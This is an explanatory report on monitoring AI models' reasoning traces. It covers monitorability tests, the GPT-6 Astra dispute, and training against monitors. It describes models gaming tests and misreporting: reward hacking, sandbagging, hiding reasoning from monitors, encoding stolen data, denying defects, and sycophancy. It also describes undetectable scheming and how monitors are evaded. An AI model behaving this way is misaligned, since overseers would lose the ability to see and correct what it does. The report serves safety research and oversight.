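Reviewers and incident responders need to see everything. The team that repairs a task needs a description of the fault and a way to reproduce it, such as an even-length list for the median function, but seldom needs the trace. Engineers who maintain the monitor can use the verdicts to improve its instructions, since that doesn't change the monitored model's weights. People who write rewards or select training data should not have access to verdicts on individual runs.

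The verdict, the severity rating, the reviewer's comments and any score computed from them must never feed back into a reward. The same goes for preference ratings by people who have read the trace. Korbak and colleagues point out that seeing the trace could influence those ratings, which developers use to train a reward model. The reward model never reads a trace, but it can learn to give lower scores to the kinds of answer that tend to follow a suspicious trace. Flag reviewers therefore shouldn't also rate answers for training.

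For similar reasons, Korbak and colleagues don't recommend for or against showing traces to users. Users could report problems that the developer had missed, but embarrassing traces could put pressure on the developer to train the model to produce traces that look safe.

Live blocking during training needs the same care. If ending a task leaves the model with no reward, the block acts as a penalty. Anthropic modified the classifier it uses in reinforcement learning to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. Leaving every blocked attempt out of the training data would not fully solve the problem, because that is the reject filter described earlier.

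Reviewers' decisions will shape later models even if their verdicts are never used in a reward. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had never mentioned one, and was adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic undid three days of training and changed the environments. During a month-long freeze in the spring, it flagged over 10% of the environments in its training mix and reinstated them only after repairs. These decisions were sensible, and review would be pointless if nobody acted on its findings.

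When outputs or hidden tests establish a problem, the developer can base the training decision on those rather than the trace. Mythos Preview's notes, for example, appeared in its code comments and replies, where anyone could see them without opening a trace. The developer should keep a separate record of decisions based on traces alone, with the number of flags before and after each change, so that a later team can tell how much selection the traces have undergone.

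## Testing whether the trace is still informative

A record of flags shows whether their number fell after a change, but not why it fell. The share of runs that a monitor flags depends on three quantities:

flag rate = p × recall + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate

where p is the share of runs that are bad. In the earlier example, a monitor with a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% raised 650 flags on 10,000 runs, 200 of them bad. Now suppose a new model draws only about 570. If the model misbehaved half as often, the monitor would raise 575. If it misbehaved as often as before but its traces became less revealing, so that recall fell to 40%, the monitor would raise 570. A small drop in the false-alarm rate, from 5% to 4.2%, would give 572 with no change in either the misbehaviour or the recall.

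### Evidence that separates better behaviour from concealment

Outcome checks that don't use the trace measure p directly. If hidden tests still find 200 bad runs in 10,000, the model's behaviour hasn't improved, and the monitor's recall is the share of those 200 runs that it flagged.

Many tasks have no hidden tests, so the operator also needs known bad runs, and the new model has to produce them. Replaying an old transcript tests only the monitor, which would still catch it even if the new model had stopped mentioning its hacks. The operator can give the new model the faulty tasks left over from earlier repairs, or instruct it to misbehave and delete the instruction before the monitor reads the run. Instructed misbehaviour is easier to collect but less realistic, since a model may write more openly about misbehaviour when it has been told to misbehave than when it takes a shortcut on its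 own.

A recall of 60% could be a decline or could have been the level all along. To show which, an earlier checkpoint should attempt the same tasks under the same monitor. About 80 bad runs from each model are enough to detect a fall in recall from 80% to 60% fairly reliably.

The halved flag count for GPT-6 Astra, mentioned near the start, could reflect less misbehavior or less revealing traces. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an outcome check by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. False labels can be detected without the trace, so a less revealing trace can't explain that gap. However, in 41.1% of samples at one of its higher effort settings, Astra remarked on being tested, and Apollo doesn't consider the low rates substantial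 evidence about Astra's alignment. Astra's traces had also become less revealing, so the flags may well have fallen for both reasons.

### OpenAI's monitorability tests

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., OpenAI, December 2025) describes 13 evaluations, of three types, that measure how much a monitor can learn from a model's traces, actions or both.

In an intervention test, researchers ask a model the same question with and without some influence, such as a hint that a Stanford professor favours answer D. More natural versions add a patient's own diagnosis to a medical case, or present the user as the author of a story when the model has to judge that author's conduct. The monitor then decides whether the influence affected the answer.

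Scoring these tests is awkward because the model might have chosen D anyway. Suppose it picks D 25% of the time without the hint, by guessing among four options. With the hint, it follows the professor 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, so it picks D 85% of the time. The hint has raised the rate by 60 points, which means it must account for at least 60/85, or 71%, of the D answers. Guan and colleagues therefore divide the share of D answers that the monitor flags by 71%, and cap the result at 1:

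recall = min(1, share flagged / minimum share due to the hint)

This is lenient. In the example, the model followed the hint in 80 of its 85 D answers (94%), so a monitor could miss a quarter of those 80 and still get a perfect score. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) uses a narrower definition that counts only answers that would have been different without the hint. Under either definition, it is generally impossible to tell which individual answers the hint caused. The tests are most precise when the model rarely gives the target answer without the hint.

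Process tests use problems with only a few known ways to solve them. In one physics problem, the model must find a muon's speed from its lifetime and the distance it travels before it decays. Experts listed three valid routes to the answer. If the model answers correctly, the monitor has to find one of those routes in the model's trace. These tests measure only recall, because a model with a wrong answer may have followed a valid route and then made an arithmetic mistake.

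Outcome-property tests check a property of the result that the developer can establish without the trace. For example, if a coding task is impossible and the model's code still passes the tests, the model must have cheated. Monitors caught most misbehaviour of this type. The clearest exception was a set of tasks with missing information or broken tools, where the model could falsely report success. A model probably doesn't need to write out any reasoning to tell such a lie.

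A monitor that read only the traces did much better than one that read only the actions and answers, and longer traces were generally easier to monitor. So an operator can sometimes get a more informative trace by running a smaller model at a high enough effort setting to match a larger model's ability, though this takes more compute. Asking the model follow-up questions about its work also improved monitoring. During reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, average monitorability rose early and then stayed mostly steady, apart from a considerable dip midway through the Codex run. But the only monitors were OpenAI models, which may have inflated the scores of OpenAI's own models.

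Guan and colleagues also checked whether the tests could detect damage. They rewarded one model for traces that made its later actions hard to predict. Its traces shrank drastically, some to filler words such as "Weasel", and its score dropped. They penalised a second model for mentioning three topics, including reward hacking. Its score fell slightly on the impossible coding tasks but not in general, perhaps because those topics seldom came up in training.

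The second result shows that an average can hide a drop on a single test. If a model's score falls by 0.2 on one of 13 tests, its average falls by only about 0.015. An operator who is worried about a particular kind of misbehaviour therefore needs a test for that kind.

Noise can also make a trace seem less informative than it is. During o3's training, the score on one test fell because the intervention had almost stopped changing the model's behaviour, leaving little to detect. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the datasets along with a correction for this. The correction uses one set of responses to find questions where the intervention changes the model's behaviour and a separate set to calculate the score. Using the same responses for both would favour questions where the effect looked large by chance, as the *Beam Model Technical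 Report* (2026) explains. That report applies the public tests to Beam, a model from a different developer, with 30 responses per question in each condition. Beam matched GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model of similar size, on the process tests.

### A higher score can mean more work per catch

The simple form of OpenAI's metric, used earlier, is recall × (1 − false-alarm rate). The table shows the scores for the three versions of Anwar and colleagues' coding model alongside the review times for a queue in which 2% of runs are bad.

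| Version | Score | Recall minus false-alarm rate | Hours of review per bad run found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evading | 0.01 | −1.5 points | 16 |
| Repaired with the constraint | 0.36 | 33.5 points | 1.0 |
| Repaired without the constraint | 0.44 | 34.4 points | 3.2 |

The version repaired without the constraint scores highest, but reviewers using it spend about three times as long per bad run found. By design, the metric doesn't depend on how common bad runs are, so developers can compare models that misbehave at different rates. Moving from the constrained repair to the unconstrained one adds 47 flags for each extra bad run caught when 2% of runs are bad, but would add about two if half were bad.

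The score also depends on how often the monitor raises flags, even if it raises them at random. A monitor that flags a random share q of runs scores q(1 − q), or 0.25 for a coin toss. The operator of the evading model could therefore raise its score from 0.01 to 0.25 by flagging runs with a coin toss. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from recall avoids this, because the difference is zero for any random monitor. The two repaired versions are almost equal by that measure.

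Other researchers use similar names for different calculations. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a "monitorability score" that adjusts recall for the effect of the intervention but subtracts nothing for false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every run would score a perfect 1. Scores from different papers are comparable only if the formulas match, and the underlying rates are more useful than any of the scores.

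### How well models control their traces

All of these tests require some behaviour for the monitor to find. Two indirect measures don't, and they can give earlier warning.

One measure is controllability, or how well a model follows instructions about its own trace. OpenAI's test suite, CoT-Control, has over 13,000 tasks that each pair an ordinary test question with an instruction such as to avoid certain keywords or write only in lowercase. Models were still poor at this in March 2026, when OpenAI found that larger models had more control and that longer reasoning and further training after pretraining reduced it.

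Six months later, Astra was much better at controlling its trace. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question, which asked for the official known as the "masked man on the white horse". Its trace described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, but it still answered correctly. Astra's control increased especially during reinforcement learning, unlike that of earlier models.

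A model with more control over its trace isn't always harder to monitor. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared control and monitorability across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on both the instruction and the monitorability test. For example, a model may be able to write in alternating capitals and still describe its hacks.

OpenAI tested more directly whether Astra would use its control to evade monitoring. It instructed the model to attack a decoy server. When the prompt didn't mention monitoring, a monitor that read only traces caught every successful attack. Its recall fell substantially when a message told Astra that the monitor was present and couldn't see tool calls. Nobody had asked Astra to hide anything, though the message practically told it how to evade the monitor. Astra's traces became much shorter, and some successful attacks had no trace at all.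 A monitor that could see the actions still caught every attack.

In another test, OpenAI asked Astra to answer questions badly on purpose (sandbagging). Mentioning the monitor made no clear difference. But when the prompt also told the model to evade detection, the trace monitor caught less than 11% of Astra's sandbagged answers, compared with nearly 100% of Sol's. Checking the model's actions helps little here, because a deliberately wrong answer looks like an honest mistake.

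### How much a model can do without a trace

The other indirect measure is what a model can do without writing a trace. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated Astra's time horizon on mathematics problems, which measures the difficulty of the problems it can solve by how long they take people. Without a trace, the time horizon was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol.

This weakens the necessity argument from the start of the report, because reasoning that once had to pass through the trace can now happen in the activations. But skill at mathematics may not carry over to planning an attack, so this doesn't show that Astra can plan half an hour's worth of sabotage without reasoning in the trace.

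Models still seem to need written reasoning for harder work. OpenAI asked Astra to solve mathematics problems secretly during a software task and hide the answers in its code. The problems normally took the model between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra could solve them, but a monitor that read everything and looked for irrelevant mathematics always detected the work. OpenAI found no sign that the model could hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text. Because the monitor was set up to look for mathematics, these results are better evidence that the reasoning was visible than that an everyday monitor would have caught it.

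In November 2026, OpenAI published a study of what affects both measures. Certain changes in architecture improved models' ability to reason without a trace. So did lower perplexity, meaning better text prediction, in the base model, which is the network before it is trained to reason or follow instructions. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over the trace.

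OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but it bases its forecast that traces will become harder to monitor on them. These causes are concerning because none of them requires a mistake. Lower perplexity is a central aim of pretraining, and a developer can't simply give it up to protect the trace. draganover (2026) collects more evidence of the link in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and asks all leading developers to publish how perplexity relates to their models' time horizons without a trace, as OpenAI has done. The evidence is largely correlational, but it would let developers anticipate a decline before they finish training a model.

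### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Astra's release on 3 September 2026 started a public argument about these trends. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers said the model seemed to reason less in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned against a race toward models that can't be monitored. He had co-written the position paper with Korbak and colleagues that asked developers to measure and report this kind of change.

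OpenAI didn't deny the decline, most of which came from shorter traces that omitted or weakened the evidence, including a larger number that were empty or nearly empty. The gap between Astra and Sol mostly closed when OpenAI compared traces of equal length, but it remained in some cases. In one medical test, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its trace gave reasons that seemed independent of that opinion. On impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol more openly called it a way around the constraint.

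The cause is less clear. According to Davies and Bearman, the press reported that Astra is a "looped transformer", but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. A looped transformer sends information through the same layers several times before it produces a token. The model can therefore use a result from a later layer in further computation without writing it down, so it has less need for a written trace.

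OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct grading pressure on Astra's traces, and quite confident that architectural changes don't explain the model's greater control over them. The second claim doesn't rule out that the architecture helped Astra reason without a trace, and OpenAI's November study found that some architectural changes do help models do this. OpenAI also found that control over the trace and the ability to reason without one rose together.

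The absence of direct grading also doesn't rule out the indirect pressures described earlier, such as rewards on answers or traces inherited from older models. If OpenAI's account of the training is accurate, Astra is good evidence that a trace can lose much of its value without anyone grading it, but weaker evidence that no pressure of any kind was involved. An operator has to respond to the loss either way, and auditing the graders would not have prevented it.

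Other developers report similar trends. Davies and Bearman note that Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models and that Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging" to monitor than past models, though its traces remain legible and informative. Taylor and colleagues at AISI, who have tested several leading models before release, found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

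### What developers disclose, and how to read it

Davies and Bearman propose five indicators for developers to publish. They checked the disclosures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind up to mid-October 2026. No company had reported all five, but each indicator had appeared in at least one company's reports, so publishing the full set is feasible.

| Indicator | What to look for | Example from the testing of Astra |
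|---|---|---|
| Outside access | Which outsiders read the raw traces, and what they learned about the architecture | Apollo could read Astra's traces for two days, but never had access to Sol's |
| Readability | A legibility score on a standard scale | OpenAI described some of Astra's wording as mildly euphemistic |
| Faithfulness | Tests of whether the trace reflects what influenced the answer | The trace hid the influence of a patient's opinion |
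| Detection | The share of harmful runs that evade the monitor | Evasion in a sabotage test was close to zero when a specialised monitor read everything |
| Uplift | The gain from reading traces as well as actions | Monitors that read traces did substantially better than those limited to actions |

Most of this disclosure is voluntary and relies on private tests that outsiders can't repeat. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that companies develop and publish standard evaluations. According to Constantin, the EU's code of practice turns what the position paper requests into a filing to the EU's AI Office. Davies and Bearman acknowledge that publicity has limits as an incentive, since OpenAI reported Astra's decline and still released it.

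A reader of a system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) should first find out which monitor produced the figures. On a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, a specialised trace monitor caught nearly all of Sol's sandbagging, while the first layer of OpenAI's production system, which read the whole run, caught almost none of it. A reader who saw only the specialised monitor's result would learn very little about the protection in daily use.

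Effort settings also matter because a monitor in deployment has to work with traces of whatever length the model writes. Comparing traces of equal length shows only whether a model now reveals less per token. At medium effort, Astra wrote much shorter traces than Sol and scored lower on almost every test.

Each test result needs an explanation and a sample size. On one sabotage test, Astra's score under an action-only monitor rose partly because Astra hid stolen figures in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol had used subtler methods such as acrostics. Astra intended to hide the figures no less than Sol did. OpenAI reports outcome tests with as few as three positive cases, and with only three, one extra miss would lower recall by 33 points.

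A model might also try to manipulate the tests. When OpenAI prompted Astra to be less monitorable, its hacks became harder to see, but it seemed unable to make them more visible than usual when asked. This suggests that a model could fake a bad monitorability score more easily than a good one. That is mildly reassuring, but the evidence comes from a single set of coding tasks, and a model could still behave more openly in tests than in deployment.

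Finally, the card should state what result would change the developer's plans. OpenAI says it will not accept further decline beyond a limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to unfamiliar situations. This kind of commitment is much easier to check if the developer names the test, the monitor and the minimum recall before it trains the next model.

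## When training the trace may be justified, and how a degraded one is repaired

A developer that sets a minimum recall also has to decide whether any benefit would justify training that lowers recall. Korbak and colleagues think a developer could reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability if supervising a model's reasoning dramatically improved its alignment. They also warn that firm commitments to protect traces in their current form could hinder more effective safety measures, though they consider it far from clear that such measures exist.

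### The case against a flat ban

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues for more openness to training against monitors, though some people want a complete ban. It quotes the blogger thezvi, who calls training on the techniques used to inspect a model's reasoning "the Most Forbidden Technique" because it teaches the model to defeat them. The argument for openness draws partly on the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. All training relies on some proxy for good behaviour, such as how good an answer looks to a grader, and developers keep grading answers even though models can fool graders too. Nanda sees no fundamental reason why training on behaviour should be fine and training on a model's internals forbidden, and thinks the answer depends on facts nobody has established yet.

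Supervising a model's reasoning could also teach it things that supervising its answers can't. For example, a model that writes a correct median function only because it thinks someone is checking gets the same output reward as one that simply does the task.

The comparison between answers and traces is imperfect, though, because a developer can check an answer with hidden tests but often uses the trace to check everything else. The essay accepts that a proxy is much more useful for evaluation if nobody has trained on it. It suggests training on several strong and varied proxies and holding others back. A reply to *When should we train against a scheming monitor* questions whether developers currently have enough independent monitors for this.

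A simple way to judge the trade is to count the bad runs that nobody flags:

unflagged bad runs = p × (1 − recall)

If 2% of runs are bad and the monitor's recall is 80%, 0.4% of all runs are bad and unflagged. Suppose that supervising the reasoning cuts bad runs to 0.5%. If recall falls to 70%, the unflagged share drops to 0.15%. If recall falls to 10%, the share rises to 0.45%, and the developer also loses most of its ability to notice if things get worse. In the Python experiment described earlier, the trace penalty reduced hacking but greatly increased the number of hacks that the monitor missed.

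This count treats all bad runs as equally serious. Another reply to the scheming essay makes a reasonable case for training on examples of frequent failures that do little harm individually. For models that might scheme, the essay itself sets a stricter test. Suppose training removes every detectable schemer and makes aligned models g times as likely relative to undetectable schemers. The chance of ending up with an undetectable schemer falls only if

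g > 1 + P(detectable schemer) / P(aligned)

In the earlier example, where 60% of candidate models were detectable schemers and 30% were aligned, g has to exceed 3 for training to lower the chance of an undetectable schemer. With g = 2, training raises the chance of an aligned model from 30% to 86%, but it also raises the chance of an undetectable schemer from 10% to 14%. The more often the monitor catches separately trained models scheming, the larger g has to be. A developer could estimate g by training against some monitors and testing with others, though according to the essay the estimate might not hold in situations nobody measured.

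I would therefore want a good deal of evidence before accepting the trade.

The fault should be one the developer can't fix in the task or the grader. Misbehaviour should fall sharply on checks that don't use the trace, while monitor recall on known bad runs should barely fall for any serious kind of misbehaviour. At least one good monitor has to stay out of training, and the result has to hold across repeated runs. The most encouraging case described earlier, a better-instructed monitor on mathematics problems, would fail the last condition because one of its three training runs collapsed into hacking.

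### Rewarding information instead of innocence

Penalizing flagged traces rewards the model for producing traces that look innocent. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* proposes rewarding informative traces instead, by increasing the conditional mutual information between trace and output. Without this shared information, no monitor can benefit from the trace. Anwar and colleagues later turned this reward into a method for repairing degraded traces.

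The model attempts each prompt several times, producing n traces and n answers. Training then scores each answer under its own trace and under every trace in the group:

score of run i = [ ln π(yᵢ | x, zᵢ) − ln( average over k of π(yᵢ | x, zₖ) ) ] / length of yᵢ

The score is high when the answer is much more likely after its own trace than after a typical trace for the same prompt. Dividing by length removes the incentive to write long answers.

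In this example, a model makes four attempts at the median function. For simplicity, the example assumes the model can write only two programs, one that handles every list and one that omits the case for even-length lists. It also leaves out the division by length.

| Trace | Program submitted | Probability under its own trace | Average over the four traces | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Both tests have odd length, so I can skip the even case" | Skips the even case | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.59 |
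| "For even lengths, average the middle two" | Handles every list | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.59 |
| "Sort the list first" | Skips the even case | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "Sort the list first" | Handles every list | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The admission gets the same score as the honest plan because each makes it clear which program will follow. The vague traces score zero. If the model had written the second trace but then skipped the even case, that run would have scored ln(0.1/0.5), or −1.61.

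Anwar and colleagues also cap scores at the group's 75th percentile, so that training concentrates on the least informative traces instead of making clear ones clearer. They then limit how far the model can change the answers it gives after a particular trace.

The limit is meant to prevent private codes. A model could learn to write "sort the list first" before a hack and "start by sorting the list" before an honest solution. Its traces would then predict its programs perfectly, but a human reader would learn nothing from them. The starting model writes much the same code after either phrase, so the method penalises the new model for treating them differently. The information reward changes only how the model writes traces, and the penalty applies only to how it writes answers.

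The calculation uses only the model's own probabilities. It doesn't use a monitor's verdict or any label for good or bad behaviour, so the model can't get more reward by exploiting a particular monitor's mistakes.

### Revealing a strategy or replacing it

A model that hacks silently can become more predictable by continuing to hack and saying so, which Anwar and colleagues call revelation. It can also switch to honest plans followed by honest code, which they call replacement. The reward does not favor either change. The outcome depends on what the starting model can already do, so replacement is impossible for a model that never finds honest solutions.

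The researchers tested which had happened in their coding model by having one version write the trace and another write the code. The table shows the share of tasks solved properly.

| Source of the trace | Evading model writes the code | Repaired model writes the code |
|---|---|---|
| Evading model | 12.0% | 10.8% |
| Repaired model | 47.6% | 48.2% |

Nearly all the improvement came from the traces. The evading model could already write correct code when given a good plan, so the repair mostly replaced hacks with honest work. The remaining hacks also became easier to detect (see the recall figures given earlier), which suggests that the model revealed some hacking it would otherwise have hidden.

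A developer should therefore expect a repair to change what the model does, and repeat the model's safety and capability tests afterwards. The limit on private codes doesn't prevent such changes, because the model can still produce different traces.

### Preventing the damage and undoing it

The information-theory paper added its reward while still training against a monitor. The model gradually stopped hacking in the Python environment and never hacked in the mathematics environment. In the Lean environment, hacking fell substantially but didn't disappear, and the monitor's accuracy held up less well.

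For comparison, the researchers also rewarded traces that led the monitor to the correct verdict, which requires a correct label for every run. The information reward nearly matched this method's final monitor accuracy on Python and mathematics without any labels, though the researchers chose a different weight and cap for the reward in each environment. According to Anwar and colleagues, earlier work that rewarded monitor accuracy directly found only limited and inconsistent gains, perhaps because the model can learn little from a right-or-wrong verdict about how to change its trace.

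The repair method's most striking result was on the customer-service model that had learned about its monitor from invented documents. The last column is the denial rate multiplied by the share of denials the monitor missed.

| Version | Runs that deny a real defect | Denials flagged | Unflagged denials, as a share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.7% | 0% | 0.7% |
| After the documents | 55.6% | 39.5% | 34% |
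| Repaired | 24.5% | 93.1% | 1.7% |
| Rewarded for longer traces | 15.8% | 38.8% | 10% |

The repair removed about 95% of the unflagged denials and barely changed the length of the traces. But the repaired model still denied defects far more often than the original, so a developer that still has the original would do better to go back to it.

Guan and colleagues found that longer traces are usually easier to monitor, but in the last row, rewarding length alone didn't raise recall. The low denial rate in that row is misleading because the model refused to answer in 67% of the runs counted. That count leaves out 216 of the 800 runs, which never finished or ran too long.

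Repairing compressed traces worked less well. On difficult science questions, the method recovered 56.3% of the lost coverage and legibility score while keeping 80.2% of the savings in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 23.6%. Compression had cut accuracy there from 78% to 59%, and the repair raised it only to 64%. Rewarding length was competitive with the method on compressed traces, so a developer who has compressed traces too far might try that simpler approach first.

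Without the limit on private codes, accuracy on the science questions fell from 46.6% to 27.4%, traces grew to nearly four times the length, and their scores got worse.

The method also helped a model whose traces nobody had deliberately degraded. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a monitor read partial traces and predicted whether the response would be safe. The method raised the monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe responses) from 63.8% to 74.6%, even though the traces got shorter. Rewarding length lowered balanced accuracy to 58.6%.

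### Training traces to predict a different answer

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, instead reward traces that help a second model, the simulator, predict the first model's answers. The first model answers a question with a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and the same question without it. The simulator reads the trace and answer from the version with the hint and predicts the answer to the version without it. To make the prediction easy, the trace has to accurately show whether the hint changed the answer.

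If the simulator predicts wrongly, the model gets up to ten attempts to rewrite its own trace so that it states the influence openly. Training then makes the successful rewrite more likely and the original trace less likely. In one example, the model judges whether it was wrong to eat a donut that someone's husband was saving, and the prompt suggests that it wasn't. After training, the model argues in its trace that it was wrong, then writes that it will adjust its response to match the user's view. The answer is as sycophantic as before, but a monitor can now find the reason in the trace.

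On a set of logic questions, the monitor's recall rose from 12% to 87% with a false-alarm rate below 3%, so a flag had a likelihood ratio of at least 29. Rewriting was about five times faster than reinforcement learning alone and worked better on unfamiliar hints, without making traces longer. A developer can run a small version of the experiment for about six dollars.

The gains were narrow, however. The score, which is the geometric mean of recall and the share of harmless runs left unflagged, rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one. When the second question differed in more general ways, predictions improved by only about two percentage points, and training on one kind of question didn't help with the other.

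Hacks learned from a faulty reward are harder to target, because there may be no hint to remove from the prompt. For the median function, a developer could leave the visible tests out of the second version of the prompt and have the simulator predict whether the code would change. This method would need its own experiment, because Hase and Potts tested only questions with two possible answers and describe their hints as somewhat artificial.

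### What could still go wrong

Both methods put optimisation pressure on the trace to reveal more. This is much better than pressure to look innocent, but the model is still learning to write traces that earn a reward.

Informative traces also don't have to be readable. Mutual information would be just as high if innocent-looking traces always came before hacks and suspicious ones always came before honest work. The limit on private codes compares the model with its starting point, so it discourages new codes but would tend to preserve any code the model had learned before the repair.

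A model might also copy its answer into the trace. Copying seems to explain little of the improvement so far. When Anwar and colleagues deleted the copied passages from the coding model's traces, recall fell only from 37.4% to 35.6%. But in the information-theory paper's stress test, telling a model that the grader rewarded predictable answers raised the share of traces with two or more copies of the answer from 4% to 55%, and the information score rose by about a quarter. A judge found explicit gaming in only about 1% of runs, which may understate the problem, since a model can copy its answer without saying why.

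Nobody has shown that a repair survives further training, as Anwar and colleagues note, and later training could plausibly raise or lower monitorability. Xiong and colleagues found that training on overly hard tasks produced almost no gain in monitorability, and that allowing longer contexts could reduce the gains even while performance improved. A developer who puts a repaired model back into an environment with the old faulty grader should expect trouble.

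Deliberate evasion is a separate problem. OpenAI warns that if models can reshape their reasoning when they know it is being monitored, they could look safer in evaluations than they are. The compression repair didn't make this much easier. After adjusting for length, the compressed model followed instructions about its trace 6.1% of the time, and the repaired versions did so 6.0% to 7.0% of the time. But this test measures instruction-following, and a model with its own reasons to hide something might behave differently.

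The method may also be hard to use on long agent runs. Scoring 16 answers under 16 traces takes 256 calculations for each prompt, and an agent's later actions depend on the results of its earlier ones. Anwar and colleagues expect the amount of computation to grow as tasks involve more steps.

### Roll back, retrain or repair

A developer who finds a degraded trace should fix the cause before repairing the model, because a repaired model trained with the same grader will probably degrade again. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have changed its process as soon as it noticed its first exposure error.

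The right response then depends on the cause.

| Cause | First response | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A grader read traces late in training | Roll back | An earlier checkpoint may be undamaged |
| Faulty tasks taught silent hacking | Fix the tasks and retrain from before the hacking began | The behaviour needs fixing as well as the trace |
| Training documents described the monitor | Remove them and retrain, or repair if that costs too much | Repair worked well in one experiment but left many denials |
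| A length penalty cut too much | Relax the penalty, then repair | The model may keep most of the savings |
| The model no longer needs to write its reasoning down | Rely more on actions and other monitors | An older checkpoint may have the same ability |

Rolling back is usually the safest choice when a good checkpoint exists, because it restores the trace from before the training that damaged it. With 16 saved checkpoints, a developer can find the last good one in four tests by starting in the middle and halving the range each time, as long as recall fell once and stayed low.

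The reason for rolling back also matters. Rolling back because the monitor's recall fell favours visible misbehaviour, as explained earlier, but restarting whenever the monitor catches the model scheming favours hidden misbehaviour. As one reply to the scheming essay notes, such restarts remove detectable schemers without improving the odds that a remaining model is aligned rather than scheming undetectably.

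An unchanged average score isn't enough reason to skip a rollback, because a narrow loss like the one Redwood Research imagined could leave the average unchanged. If the grader might have penalised a particular kind of admission, the developer should look for that admission in traces from before and after the exposure.

Retraining makes sense when the damage began too early for a rollback, or when the training data itself is at fault. Repair is the fallback when rollback and retraining would both cost too much. The developer should test the repaired model on known bad runs not used in the repair, using several monitors and prompts that do and don't mention monitoring. It should also remeasure recall and the false-alarm rate before setting a threshold for review.
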